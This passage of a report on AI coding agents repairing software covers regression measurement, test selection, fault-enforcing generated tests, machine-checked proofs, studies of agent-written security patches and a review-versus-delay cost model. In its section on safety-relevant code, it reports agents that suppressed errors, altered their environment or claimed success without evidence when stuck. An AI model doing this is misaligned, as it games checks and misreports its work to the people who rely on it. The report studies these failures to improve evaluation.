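The gate can also count a skipped test as passing. If the test runner crashes before reaching T2, it reports no failure for T2. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends keeping the name and result of each test to prevent this.

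### Planning several edits as one patch

Multi2Fixer, built by Hu and colleagues, compiles the patch and runs the tests only after every place that needs editing has an edit. A coordinator agent draws a graph of how these places depend on one another and picks the next one to edit. Three other agents each propose an edit, and the coordinator chooses among them, partly by how well each fits the edits already made. It can return to an earlier edit if a later one shows that the earlier one was wrong.

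The table shows how many of 372 Java bugs with several edits each version of the system repaired correctly.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All edits written at once | 52 | 73 |
| One at a time, in random order | 79 | 113 |
| One at a time, in the order of the human patch | 81 | 116 |
| One at a time, in the coordinator's order | 89 | 129 |

Most of the gain came from making the edits one at a time. For GPT-3.5, doing so in random order added 27 of the 37 additional repairs. Some of those 27 may come from having three proposals to choose from, because Hu and colleagues kept the number of proposals equal only across the last three rows. The other 10 repairs came from choosing a good order instead of a random one, which is the part of the design most directly aimed at coupling.

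The researchers also told the system which functions were faulty, which an agent normally doesn't know. With GPT-3.5, the full system produced a patch that passed every available test for 124 bugs, but a manual comparison with the human fix confirmed only 89. Wrong patches therefore passed the tests for more than a quarter of the 124 bugs.

Planning broke down on the largest repairs. On 11 of the 16 bugs that needed at least ten edits, the coordinator reached the 20-step limit because it kept revising places it had already repaired. Hu and colleagues do not report whether earlier versions came back, so it is unclear whether this was oscillation. In 7 of 20 other failures they examined, the right edit in one place depended on decisions in several others, so there was no natural place to start.

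Newer agents may need less help of this kind. Claude Code repaired most of the PolyHunk bugs without a separate coordinator.

In *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026), a planner lists the required changes and what must stay the same, an editor applies the list literally, and a verifier runs the tests. If a test fails, the editor gets up to three more rounds. The system completed 68.6% of tasks, compared with 60.0% for a single agent.

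The additional rounds contributed 17.4 points, so the first attempt scored about 51%. The plan alone therefore does not explain the system's lead. Tarshish and colleagues also say that the system eliminated regression errors, but the verifier could run the same tests that defined success. Some regressions would probably remain if the tests were hidden.

### Choosing tests by what a change can affect

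Running every test after every edit is the safest policy, but it can take too long in a large project. Running only the tests nearest to the edit is fast but misses failures in coupled code. For example, T1, which tests `read_temperature` alone, passes after the repair of A.

*TDAD* describes a tool that looks further. It reads a Python project and records which functions call one another, which files import one another and which tests exercise which code. From this it scores each test that a change might affect:

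$$\text{score} = 0.7\,w + 0.3\,c$$

Here *w* depends on the type of connection and *c* on how reliable the connection is. A test that directly exercises the changed code scores 0.97, one that reaches it through a chain of up to three calls scores 0.66, and one connected only by an import scores 0.49. In the fever alarm example, T2 and T3 run the alarm, which calls `read_temperature`, so the tool would select them as well as T1. T2 would reveal the silent alarm.

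The tool gives the agent this information as a plain text file that lists the relevant tests for each source file. The researchers tried it on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model:

| Set-up | Patches produced | Existing tests broken | Patches that broke at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 86 | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 30.2% |
| Told to write tests first | 75 | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 33.3% |
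| Also given the list of tests | 74 | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) | 33.3% |

Patches made with the list were no less likely to break something, although *TDAD* presents the result as a 70% reduction in regressions. The agent with the list broke 407 fewer tests, and two tasks account for 390 of these. On one, broken tests fell from 322 to 12. On the other, the unaided agent broke all 80 tests, and the agent with the list produced no patch. Without these two tasks, the unaided agent broke 1.8% of tests and the agent with the list broke 1.7%. The list may have prevented one very bad patch, but the experiment gives little reason to think that it prevents ordinary regressions.

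The tool also misses connections that do not appear in the code as calls or imports. For example, if one function saves a temperature to a file and another reads it later, the graph does not connect them.

Finding the right test is also useless if the gate doesn't use its result. *Synapse* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied test selection to written instructions for AI agents. Following an instruction to leave out units when answering questions about documents, one agent gave a company's turnover as "41,809.82" when the figure in the document was "41,809.82 crores", which is ten million times larger.

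Their system identified related instructions and used those relations to choose tests. In two recorded runs, this added tests for 23 of 37 patches. One added test showed that the patch for the missing units had broken the answer to a question about a receipt by inserting a comma after "Pounds". The final check still accepted the patch because it required only that more tests pass in a separate set. A stray comma does little harm, but the same rule could have accepted a patch that produced a wrong amount.

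### Keeping a record of rejected patches

The simplest way to stop an agent from proposing a rejected patch again is to store a fingerprint of every rejected version and refuse exact repeats. This adds almost no overhead and stops cycles that repeat exactly the same versions.

With coupled faults, a careless record of a rejected patch can mislead the agent. The repair of A is half of the correct answer, but the gate rejects it when it is submitted alone. A note that "converting the reading to Celsius failed" would steer the agent away from the only good solution. The record should include the test that broke and the rest of the code at the time, so the agent can see that the repair failed because the threshold was still in Fahrenheit.

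*TDAD* describes a trial of a loop in which Claude Code made 15 attempts to improve the test-selection tool itself. Before each attempt, it received the history of all earlier experiments. The loop undid any change that failed the tool's unit tests or lowered its score on ten benchmark tasks. It kept 4 changes and reverted 11.

The share of tasks solved reportedly rose from 12% to 60%. However, a score of 12% is not possible on ten tasks, so the first figure probably comes from a different set. The trial also had no comparison run without the history, so it cannot show how much the history helped.

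A record can also hold failures that must not return. *P2Patch* (2026), a system for repairing security holes, keeps every attack that worked against an earlier version of its patch. After each revision it reruns the original attack and the newest one, so an edit made to restore broken behaviour cannot reopen the original hole unnoticed. It replays the attacks in between only once, at the end, and rejects the patch if any of them works again. Leaving these replays to the end saves time, but gives the agent no chance to correct a patch that fails them.

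### Limiting the number of rounds

Kiecker and colleagues found that most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, but the number of worthwhile rounds depends on what information the model starts with. They tested two versions of one tool. When the first prompt included the tests, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by only 4.6%. When the model received test results only after its first attempt, the first repair raised that number by 871%. Later repairs added little in both versions.

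Because every loop in the study stops at success, these results can support a limit that saves time and money, but they say nothing about damage. If *q*₀ is the share of programs correct at the start and α the repair rate, the share completed after *n* rounds is

$$1-(1-q_0)(1-\alpha)^n$$

The damage rate does not appear in the formula, so the curve looks the same whether the model would break 1% of correct programs per round or 50%. Suppose half the programs start out correct, the repair rate is 30% and the damage rate is 20%:

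| Rounds | Correct if the loop stops at success | Correct if the loop keeps revising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 83% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% |

To measure damage, researchers have to keep asking for repairs after the program is correct, as Wang-Lin and colleagues did.

The middle column also assumes that the checks pass every correct program and reject every wrong one. With real tests, a wrong patch that passes also ends the loop. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 1% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing. If the loop runs until something passes, it will accept a wrong patch two times out of three. The tasks still open after many rounds are mostly hard ones like this, so patches accepted late deserve more suspicion than those accepted early.

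### Tests that preserve a fault

When a project has too few tests, an agent can write more, but if it works out the expected results from the code, it may write tests that expect faulty behaviour. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens.

They took 145 accepted changes to three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and made small alterations to the new code, such as reversing a comparison. They kept the alterations that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code:

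| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests in the first row, which enforce the fault, were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as the tests that reveal it. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error. Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests required an error of some kind.

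Test-writing tools usually make this worse by keeping a test only if it passes on the current code, which discards every test in the second and fourth rows. Of the remaining tests, 11% to 29% enforce the fault, depending on the project, and none reveals it.

These percentages apply only to faulty code, because every change in the study contained a planted fault. In an ordinary project, where many changes are correct, the share of enforcing tests would be lower. The faults were also artificial, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Charoosaei and colleagues did not try stronger models, but they suspect these would have the same problem, since it comes partly from the rule for keeping tests.

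A strict gate can reject a correct repair because of an enforcing test. The fifth test for the fever alarm expects a reading of 98.6, so the gate would reject the correct repair of A. Agents often can't correct the test either, because many gates sensibly forbid them to edit existing tests.

Ordinary changes to a project rarely disturb such tests. Charoosaei and colleagues put each fault back into later versions of the project, and 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still accepted it at the end of the studied history. This doesn't show that developers would leave the faults in place. In a further experiment with up to 24 planted faults at once, the other faults made an enforcing test fail in only 55 of 44,974 runs. Unrelated faults also rarely interacted in the random pairs that Gopinath and colleagues tested.

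Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Compound Maintainer Gates for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites the study and proposes running each new test on the code from before the patch, where it should fail. This check would catch the fifth test, which passes on the old program, but hardly any of the tests in the study. Charoosaei and colleagues ran the enforcing tests on the code from before each change, and in 99.8% of the comparable cases the faulty behaviour the test expected did not yet exist. The tests therefore fail on the old code, as the check requires, and pass on the patched code, which contains the fault. The check would also reject useful tests of behaviour that a patch should leave unchanged.

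A better safeguard is to take a test's expected results from a source other than the code, such as a specification or the description of the change. An agent can also report a failing new test as a possible fault instead of rewriting the test until it passes.

### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof can cover every input in a stated range. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The agent then writes a proof that the program satisfies it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so the check does not depend on trusting the agent. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

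Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications were converted from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program did this conversion, and the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

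EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs covering 239 fuzz tests. They show that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the program). There are too many such inputs to test them all.

The guarantee holds for code compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. The proofs do not cover functions that the fuzz tests never call, or the same library compiled for another processor, because the compiled instructions are different. Each patch changes the compiled program, so the agent has to supply a new proof after every repair.

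The larger gap is that a patch can run without crashing and still be wrong. All four versions of the fever alarm run without crashing, so even the one that can never sound would pass a check that required only a proof of crash-freedom. A patch that makes a library reject every file would also pass, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the output. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system.

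Some specifications describe correct results. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows its published standard. That works because someone else had already written down what zlib should do. If an agent derives the specification from faulty code, the specification can include the fault, and the agent can then produce a valid proof that the code meets it.

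Even a correct specification can miss compensating faults if it covers only the whole device. The fever alarm satisfies "The alarm sounds at 38 °C and above" with both faults present. To expose them, the specification has to state separately that `read_temperature` returns degrees Celsius and that `is_fever` compares that value with 38. The proof for each function then fails whatever the other function does, so the agent learns about both faults before repairing either.

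## Security patches written by agents

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for example to run commands on a victim's computer. A patch has to close every path to the fault, preserve everything that legitimate users rely on and introduce no new vulnerability. A project's ordinary tests mainly check that existing behaviour still works. To check the repair itself, researchers usually run a proof of concept, an input that triggers the vulnerability, on the patched code. This serves as a fail-to-pass test but covers only one path. The limitation matters more for vulnerabilities than for ordinary faults because attackers deliberately look for untested cases that users would only run into by accident.

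*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two possible patches for a bug in PHP. One corrects the logic, as PHP's developers did. The other refuses any input that seems unusual, which stops the crash but makes some legitimate calls fail. Both pass PHP's existing tests, and the second fails only the test that the developers wrote for their own fix. The second patch is an example of the over-guarding that Ma and colleagues found in ordinary programming.

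*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) tested three generations of Claude models on 112 real vulnerabilities from 84 projects. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped about 90% of the crashes, but its patches passed the developers' tests for only about 61% of the vulnerabilities. The paper calls a patch that blocks the exploit but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That goes too far when attackers are already using the exploit, since even a partial block delays them.

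### The FLAWED study

The most widely reported study of such patches is Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, published in August 2026 by a research group at the password manager company 1Password. F.L.A.W.E.D stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". The study covers six serious vulnerabilities in Linux, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the Java toolkit Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. All became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths, which makes these vulnerabilities harder to patch than typical ones.

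The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in three ways of working: writing a patch in one attempt, revising it with the help of an automatic validator, and exploring freely. Each vulnerability had nine prompts, which differed in style and in how complete and correct their information was. Some misstated the cause or the right fix. With 20 attempts at every combination, each model produced 3 × 9 × 20 = 540 patches per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480 across both models.

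The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. In the study of 112 vulnerabilities, one agent with web search did fetch the official fix within its first four actions.

Mierczuk and colleagues count a patch as successful if it closes every known way to exploit the vulnerability and makes no erroneous change to how the program behaves. They had expected more than 67% of patches to succeed. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the remaining 6,080 patches:

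| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closes the vulnerability and changes nothing else that matters | 26.0% |
| Closes the vulnerability but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the vulnerability open, adds a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The graders found that only 4.5% of patches added a new vulnerability, so about 49% simply left the old one open. Often the model closed the path used by the proof of concept but missed another path to the same fault.

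The patches in the middle row rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, or subtly altered how the program interpreted expressions. Some replaced a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones. Such a change can pass every existing test, but the program then accepts any dangerous input that nobody thought to forbid.

### A guard in front of the fault

The Spring AI vulnerability shows how a patch can stop an exploit but leave the dangerous code in place. A simplified version of the failure follows.

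1. The program takes a piece of text from a user, such as the name of a country, and inserts it into a search expression like `country == 'France'`.
2. It passes the whole expression to an evaluator, a component that works out whether the expression is true. This evaluator can do much more than compare values. It can also run commands on the server.
3. An attacker enters text with a quotation mark in it. The mark ends the country's name early, and the evaluator treats the rest of the text as part of the expression.
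4. The evaluator carries out whatever the attacker wrote there.

Both models often repaired this by escaping selected characters, which means marking them so that the evaluator reads them as plain text. The attacker's quotation mark no longer ends the name, so the proof of concept fails, while ordinary searches still work. But the evaluator can still run commands, so the attack works again if the patch misses a special character or another part of the program passes unescaped text to the evaluator. The correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that cannot run commands even when it receives unescaped text.

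The careless handling of text and the overpowered evaluator can be treated as coupled faults. Repairing either one is enough to pass a test that runs the exploit, which is the pattern with *I* = −1. The test therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer repairing the evaluator, even though that is the repair that lasts.

More than a third of the patches that closed their vulnerability were fragile in this way. According to 1Password, 17% of all patches fixed the underlying fault robustly.

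### How reliable are the rates?

Each patch received one grade from a fresh session of the language model that wrote it and one from the other model, and the published rates average the two. The paper reports that these grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time, a figure highlighted in flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026).

Some grading errors made the models look better than they were. The graders treated the official fix as the right answer, but the Linux developers' first fix contained an off-by-one error (a limit or count wrong by one), which they corrected in the next change. Of the 783 patches for this vulnerability, 248 had the same error, and the graders noticed 24 of them. Counting the other 224 as new vulnerabilities would raise the overall rate from 4.5% to roughly 8%. The count of 248 is more reliable than the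 grades because the researchers compared the code directly with the corrected fix.

The Chrome vulnerability was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. About 40% of the patches that followed the correct design only moved the mistake into a function that runs later. The graders accepted many of these as clean fixes.

The prompts, however, made the models look worse. Models given false information about the cause or the fix succeeded about 15% of the time. It is unclear how much accurate information helps, because TechRadar's *Shock horror* gives the August figure of 65% for correct guidance, while 1Password's post, revised in October, gives 31% without explaining the change. Either way, the overall success rate of 26.0% depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers included, so it does not predict the rate for a developer with a good bug report.

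Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarizes a rebuttal by the security company Trail of Bits. Some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches it examined (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit, though it acknowledged that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

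Neither company is neutral. 1Password sells security products, and Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a patching programme that FLAWED criticizes. Hussain (2026), who used to work at Trail of Bits, adds in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that former Trail of Bits staff also wrote FLAWED, and that the "peer review" it mentions was a reading by three people from the industry.

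The larger limitation is that the models wrote patches for only six vulnerabilities. Success varied greatly from one to another, so six other vulnerabilities could give a very different average. The study also has no human comparison group, and the Linux developers' own first attempt would have failed a strict check. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study left out stronger models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, that were already available to some companies.

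### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatic patching was a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed its final, held in August 2025. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source software for 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organizers had planted, and patched what they found.

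DARPA reports that the teams found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the second figure seems to be a share of all the planted vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive had earlier reported 54 found and 43 patched, out of a total of 70. With the corrected total of 63, those counts round to 86% and 68%. On those counts, the teams together patched about 80% of the vulnerabilities they found.

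The systems also found 25 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted or known about, and patched 12 of them. An early count reported by CyberScoop covered 18 of the 25, with 12 in Java programs and six in C. At that point, the systems had patched 11 of the Java vulnerabilities and none of those in C.

The organizers checked each patch against the exploits found by all seven teams. This is a better test than a single proof of concept, because a patch that blocks one exploit may fail against one that another team found. The share of submitted patches that were correct ranged from 23.3% for Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish. The winner, Team Atlanta, reached 83.8%.

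Zhang and colleagues partly credit Shellphish's result to a five-minute check in which the system fed varied inputs to the patched program. But Fuzzing Brain used a similar check and came last. Its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two projects, so its low score reflects how it submitted patches more than how well it wrote them. The rules also penalized mistakes lightly. A team that got half of its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its points on that challenge.

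Some planted vulnerabilities masked others. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, one fault made the program run until it timed out, and the repeated timeouts kept the systems from reaching two other faults. A system could have patched the first fault and continued searching the repaired program, but none did, because the teams' designers considered this too complex and risky.

In the networking program Shadowsocks, by contrast, five faults of the same type lay in one large function. Some systems recognized the pattern and repaired all five together. In doing so, three systems closed vulnerabilities for which they had no exploit.

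#### What human reviewers found

Zhang and colleagues also gave the exploits for all 63 vulnerabilities to two simpler agents, Claude Code and a small agent specialized in security patches, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two people reviewed every patch that compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests. They found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches were wrong, as were 26 of the other agent's 57.

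Several patches treated only the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for instance, the agent capped the number of repetitions and didn't fix the cause. Other patches blocked one path to the fault but missed the rest.

Some patches did damage that no test detected. A patch for an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, for a program that unpacks archives, was supposed to stop links from pointing outside the target folder, but it also rewrote harmless links. Two patches added new faults. An extra `break` statement in Shadowsocks made part of the code unreachable, and a patch for systemd, which starts and manages programs on Linux, removed a line that released memory, so systemd's memory use would slowly grow.

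### Comparing like with like

Much of the disagreement over how well agents patch vulnerabilities comes from using different measures. For the same patches, a vendor can truthfully report a success rate near 90% while a critic truthfully reports one below 50%. The table lists the two kinds of check separately.

| Test | Model | Passes the basic check | Passes the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
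| 63 AI Cyber Challenge vulnerabilities, Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 52% |
| The same 63, specialized agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 49% |
| 112 real vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 90% | about 61% |
| FLAWED's six vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 86% | 26% |

A patch passed the basic check if the exploit stopped working. In the first two rows, it also had to pass the project's tests. The stricter check was human review in those two rows, the developers' tests in the third and grading by language models in the fourth. The first two rows combine three runs per vulnerability, which favours the older model. In the last row, the 86% comes from patches selected by Trail of Bits and the 26% from the full set.

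Despite those differences, the basic check overstates success by about 30 percentage points or more in every row. It also leaves little room to measure progress by better models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored close to 90% on it.

*PatchBench* (2026) uses a stricter check from the start. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects in C and C++, and tests each patch with several malicious inputs and with harmless ones that must still work. It also moves vulnerabilities to new places and alters the surrounding code to keep models from relying on memory. According to Wheeler, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. Together, the agents therefore solved 69%, which is a fairer comparison with the 80% that the seven competition teams achieved together. The competition figure covers only vulnerabilities that a team had found, and those were probably easier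 to repair too.

Strict checks can also be wrong. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports that five security tests in a small benchmark rejected valid repairs because they differed from the official one. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points, which is much smaller than the gaps in the table.

### Patches sent to real projects

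Acceptance by a project's developers is a different kind of check on a patch. Google DeepMind announced its patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025 and said that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Researchers at the company reviewed every patch before submitting it, so the 72 fixes reflect the work of both the agent and its reviewers. We also can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many patches the reviewers rejected or the projects declined.

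In the months before Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's most capable security models, Anthropic reported finding more than 500 severe vulnerabilities in open-source software and said that its first patches were being accepted. By May 2026, the bottleneck had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them, according to Anthropic's first update on Glasswing.

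OpenAI's counterpart is Project Daybreak. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week of one part of it, in which the company's engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber and other models on 19 open-source projects. They proposed 64 public changes, and developers had accepted 37 (58%) by the time of the post. This rate is not comparable with those in the table because many of the other 27 changes were still waiting for a decision, and many of the 64 were not security patches but new tests, scanning tools and features that the developers had been meaning to add.

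People did much of the checking. Trail of Bits' engineers sorted real vulnerabilities from false alarms before the projects saw the reports, and the projects sometimes preferred to write the patches themselves. The developers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote and accepted all eight fixes within hours of receiving a set of private reports.

Human-written replacement patches are not always safer. According to flyingpenguin, the developers of the web server freenginx shipped their own fix instead of one from Trail of Bits, and their fix let any client crash the server.

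The counts for CodeMender and Patch the Planet don't track patches after acceptance, so they would still include any that developers later withdrew. Yin and colleagues found that some errors in human fixes come to light only after release. A fair comparison would follow each proposed patch for about a year and record whether the project accepted it, changed it before accepting it, or had to repair it afterwards.

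Attempts in the FLAWED study cost $2 to $3 each, so at a 26% success rate a clean patch costs roughly $10 to generate. Reviewing is also expensive, because someone has to work out which of roughly four patches is the clean one. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could often have written it. This argument is most persuasive for complex vulnerabilities like theirs, since a patch that adds a missing one-line length check takes only a minute to read.

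### Security after repeated revision

Revisions can also make a program less secure when they aren't meant to fix a vulnerability. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla, Joshi and Syed had a language model repeatedly revise programs using four kinds of prompt, and examined 400 versions of the code. After five rounds of intended improvements, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%.

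The result is consistent with a study by Wang-Lin and colleagues, in which a model that kept editing correct programs eventually broke many of them. In later rounds, an agent is less likely to repair a new vulnerability than other damage, because the program still does what its users expect and passes ordinary tests.

The closest newer study, by Agyekum and Santos, examines configuration files for cloud services. The models they tested received error messages from automatic checkers after each round. The paper reports that some security checks still went from passing to failing in 13.8% of runs, but that more than a third of these regressions disappeared later in the run. Feedback about security may therefore slow the decline or reverse it. The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies measure different things in different kinds of file. Neither study used current models.

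The size of the changes may matter as much as the number of rounds. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) examined patches for ordinary bugs from SWE-bench and found that new vulnerabilities were more likely when a patch touched more files or added more lines, and when the bug report lacked code examples or a description of the expected behaviour. Harder bugs need larger patches, so size may not be the cause. But a vague request to improve a program, repeated for several rounds, combines both warning signs, because the model has to guess what to change and rewrites more of the code each time.

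## Letting agents patch safety-relevant code, including their own

Code is safety-relevant if its failure can injure people, open a system to attack or disable a protection. The fever alarm qualifies, and so does the code that checks passwords for a website. The argument against releasing agents' patches to such code without review runs as follows:

1. Agents' patches break working behaviour often enough to matter.
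2. Automatic checks miss some of the damage.
3. In safety-relevant code, a regression that the checks miss can cost more than the original fault.
4. An independent check must therefore come before release.

### Do the premises hold?

Agents break working code often enough to matter. In the 20-request chains that Cuadron and Gupta ran, a passing test broke in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. If every request carries the same risk, that is about 1.3% to 2.8% per request. Even at the lowest rate, a team that accepts 100 patches has a 73% chance of at least one regression. The requests covered behaviour changes in general, so the rate for repairs alone may differ.

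An average can also badly understate the risk of a particular patch. An agent that repairs only the fever alarm's reading silences the alarm every time, even if the average rate is 2%.

Automatic checks miss some of this damage, and a second model reviewing the patch may miss it too. In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one by the same model, and the reviewing models told the two apart in only 4% to 19% of pairs. Models also tend to fail on the same work. On their first attempts, all ten models failed 16% of the chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one of the 280 chains to fall into either group. The chains tested how well models write code, not how well they review it, but a model prone to a mistake will probably also overlook it in another model's patch.

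Much safety-relevant code controls equipment, which makes it harder to test. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correctness of firmware, the software built into a device, depends on how it behaves while reading sensors and meeting deadlines. For example, an alarm function can return the right answer in every test on a developer's computer and still trigger the alarm too late on the device.

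Agents that get stuck sometimes weaken the checks on their work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 16,586 public issues filed for widely used coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. Agents that could not finish a task often altered their environment, suppressed errors or reported success without evidence when they should have stopped. People file issues when something goes wrong, so these counts don't give a failure rate.

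A faulty update to protective software can disable the computers it is meant to protect. In 2010, an anti-virus update mistook a core part of Windows for malware and quarantined it, and every computer that accepted the update restarted over and over. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (2011), this affected 2,500 of the 6,000 computers at one New York hospital. In Rhode Island, a third of the hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients who had no traumas.

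The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analyzed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, according to its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Software failures caused 242 of the recalls, and in 192 of those (79%) the defect came from a change made after the software's first release.

The 79% is not the failure rate of changes, because the guidance doesn't say how many changes manufacturers made. A device in use for years goes through many changes but only one first release, so changes have more chances to introduce defects. The figure also covers new features as well as repairs, and it doesn't compare the harm from each new defect with the benefit of the change. Still, defects serious enough for a recall got past manufacturers' checks 192 times in seven years, when people wrote all the code.

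All three premises hold, but the conclusion is stronger than they justify. The original fault remains during review, and reviewers miss some regressions. Whether review should come first depends on how the harm from leaving the fault in place compares with the harm from the regressions that review would catch.

### Objections to mandatory review

People also break working code, at rates that overlap with those for agents, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from agents. But companies that build safety-relevant software don't release even human patches without review. In the car industry, developers can commit a change only after it has been reviewed, traced to a requirement and checked against industry coding standards, according to *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026).

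The fair comparison is therefore between unreviewed patches by agents and reviewed patches by people. If review catches 60% of regressions, an unreviewed agent matches a reviewed person only if it causes at most 40% as many regressions per patch as the person does before review. An agent can also write far more patches than a person, so it may cause more regressions in total even at a lower rate per patch.

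Newer agents cause regressions less often. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the share of attempts with a regression fell by nearly half from Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to Opus 5.5 in September, but only by about a tenth from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol. If the trend continues, less and less ordinary code will be worth the effort of reviewing. Where a regression could kill someone, halving the rate still leaves half the expected harm. The rates also come from small Python projects and may not carry over to device software.

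Machine-checked proofs can replace review for whatever the specification covers. A person still has to review the specification, but only once per requirement rather than once per patch, which could save reviewers a lot of work.

Delay is a more serious objection, because waiting for a review can cause harm. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, they can continue while the patch is under review.

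### Weighing delay against regressions

Suppose an agent has a patch ready and a review would take *t* days. Let *h* be the expected harm per day from the unrepaired fault and *s* the chance that the patch really repairs it. Let *r* be the chance that the patch contains a regression that the automatic checks missed, *H* the harm this would do before someone noticed and rolled the patch back, and *d* the share of such regressions that the review would catch. Releasing the patch immediately is better if

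$$s\,h\,t > r\,d\,H$$

The left side is the harm avoided by not waiting, and the right side is the harm added by skipping the review. The right side includes *d* because a review prevents only the regressions that the reviewer catches.

The table applies the formula to two cases. All the numbers are illustrative, although the server's chances of repair and regression roughly match the FLAWED results.

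| | Wrong temperature on the fever alarm's display | Web server flaw under active attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per day from the fault (*h*) | $100 | $200,000 |
| Length of the review (*t*) | 10 days | 3 days |
| Chance that the patch repairs the fault (*s*) | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of an undetected regression (*r*) | 2% | 20% |
| Harm from a regression (*H*) | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Share of regressions that review catches (*d*) | 60% | 60% |
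| **Expected harm avoided by releasing now** | $900 | $300,000 |
| **Expected harm added by releasing now** | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Better choice | review first | release now |

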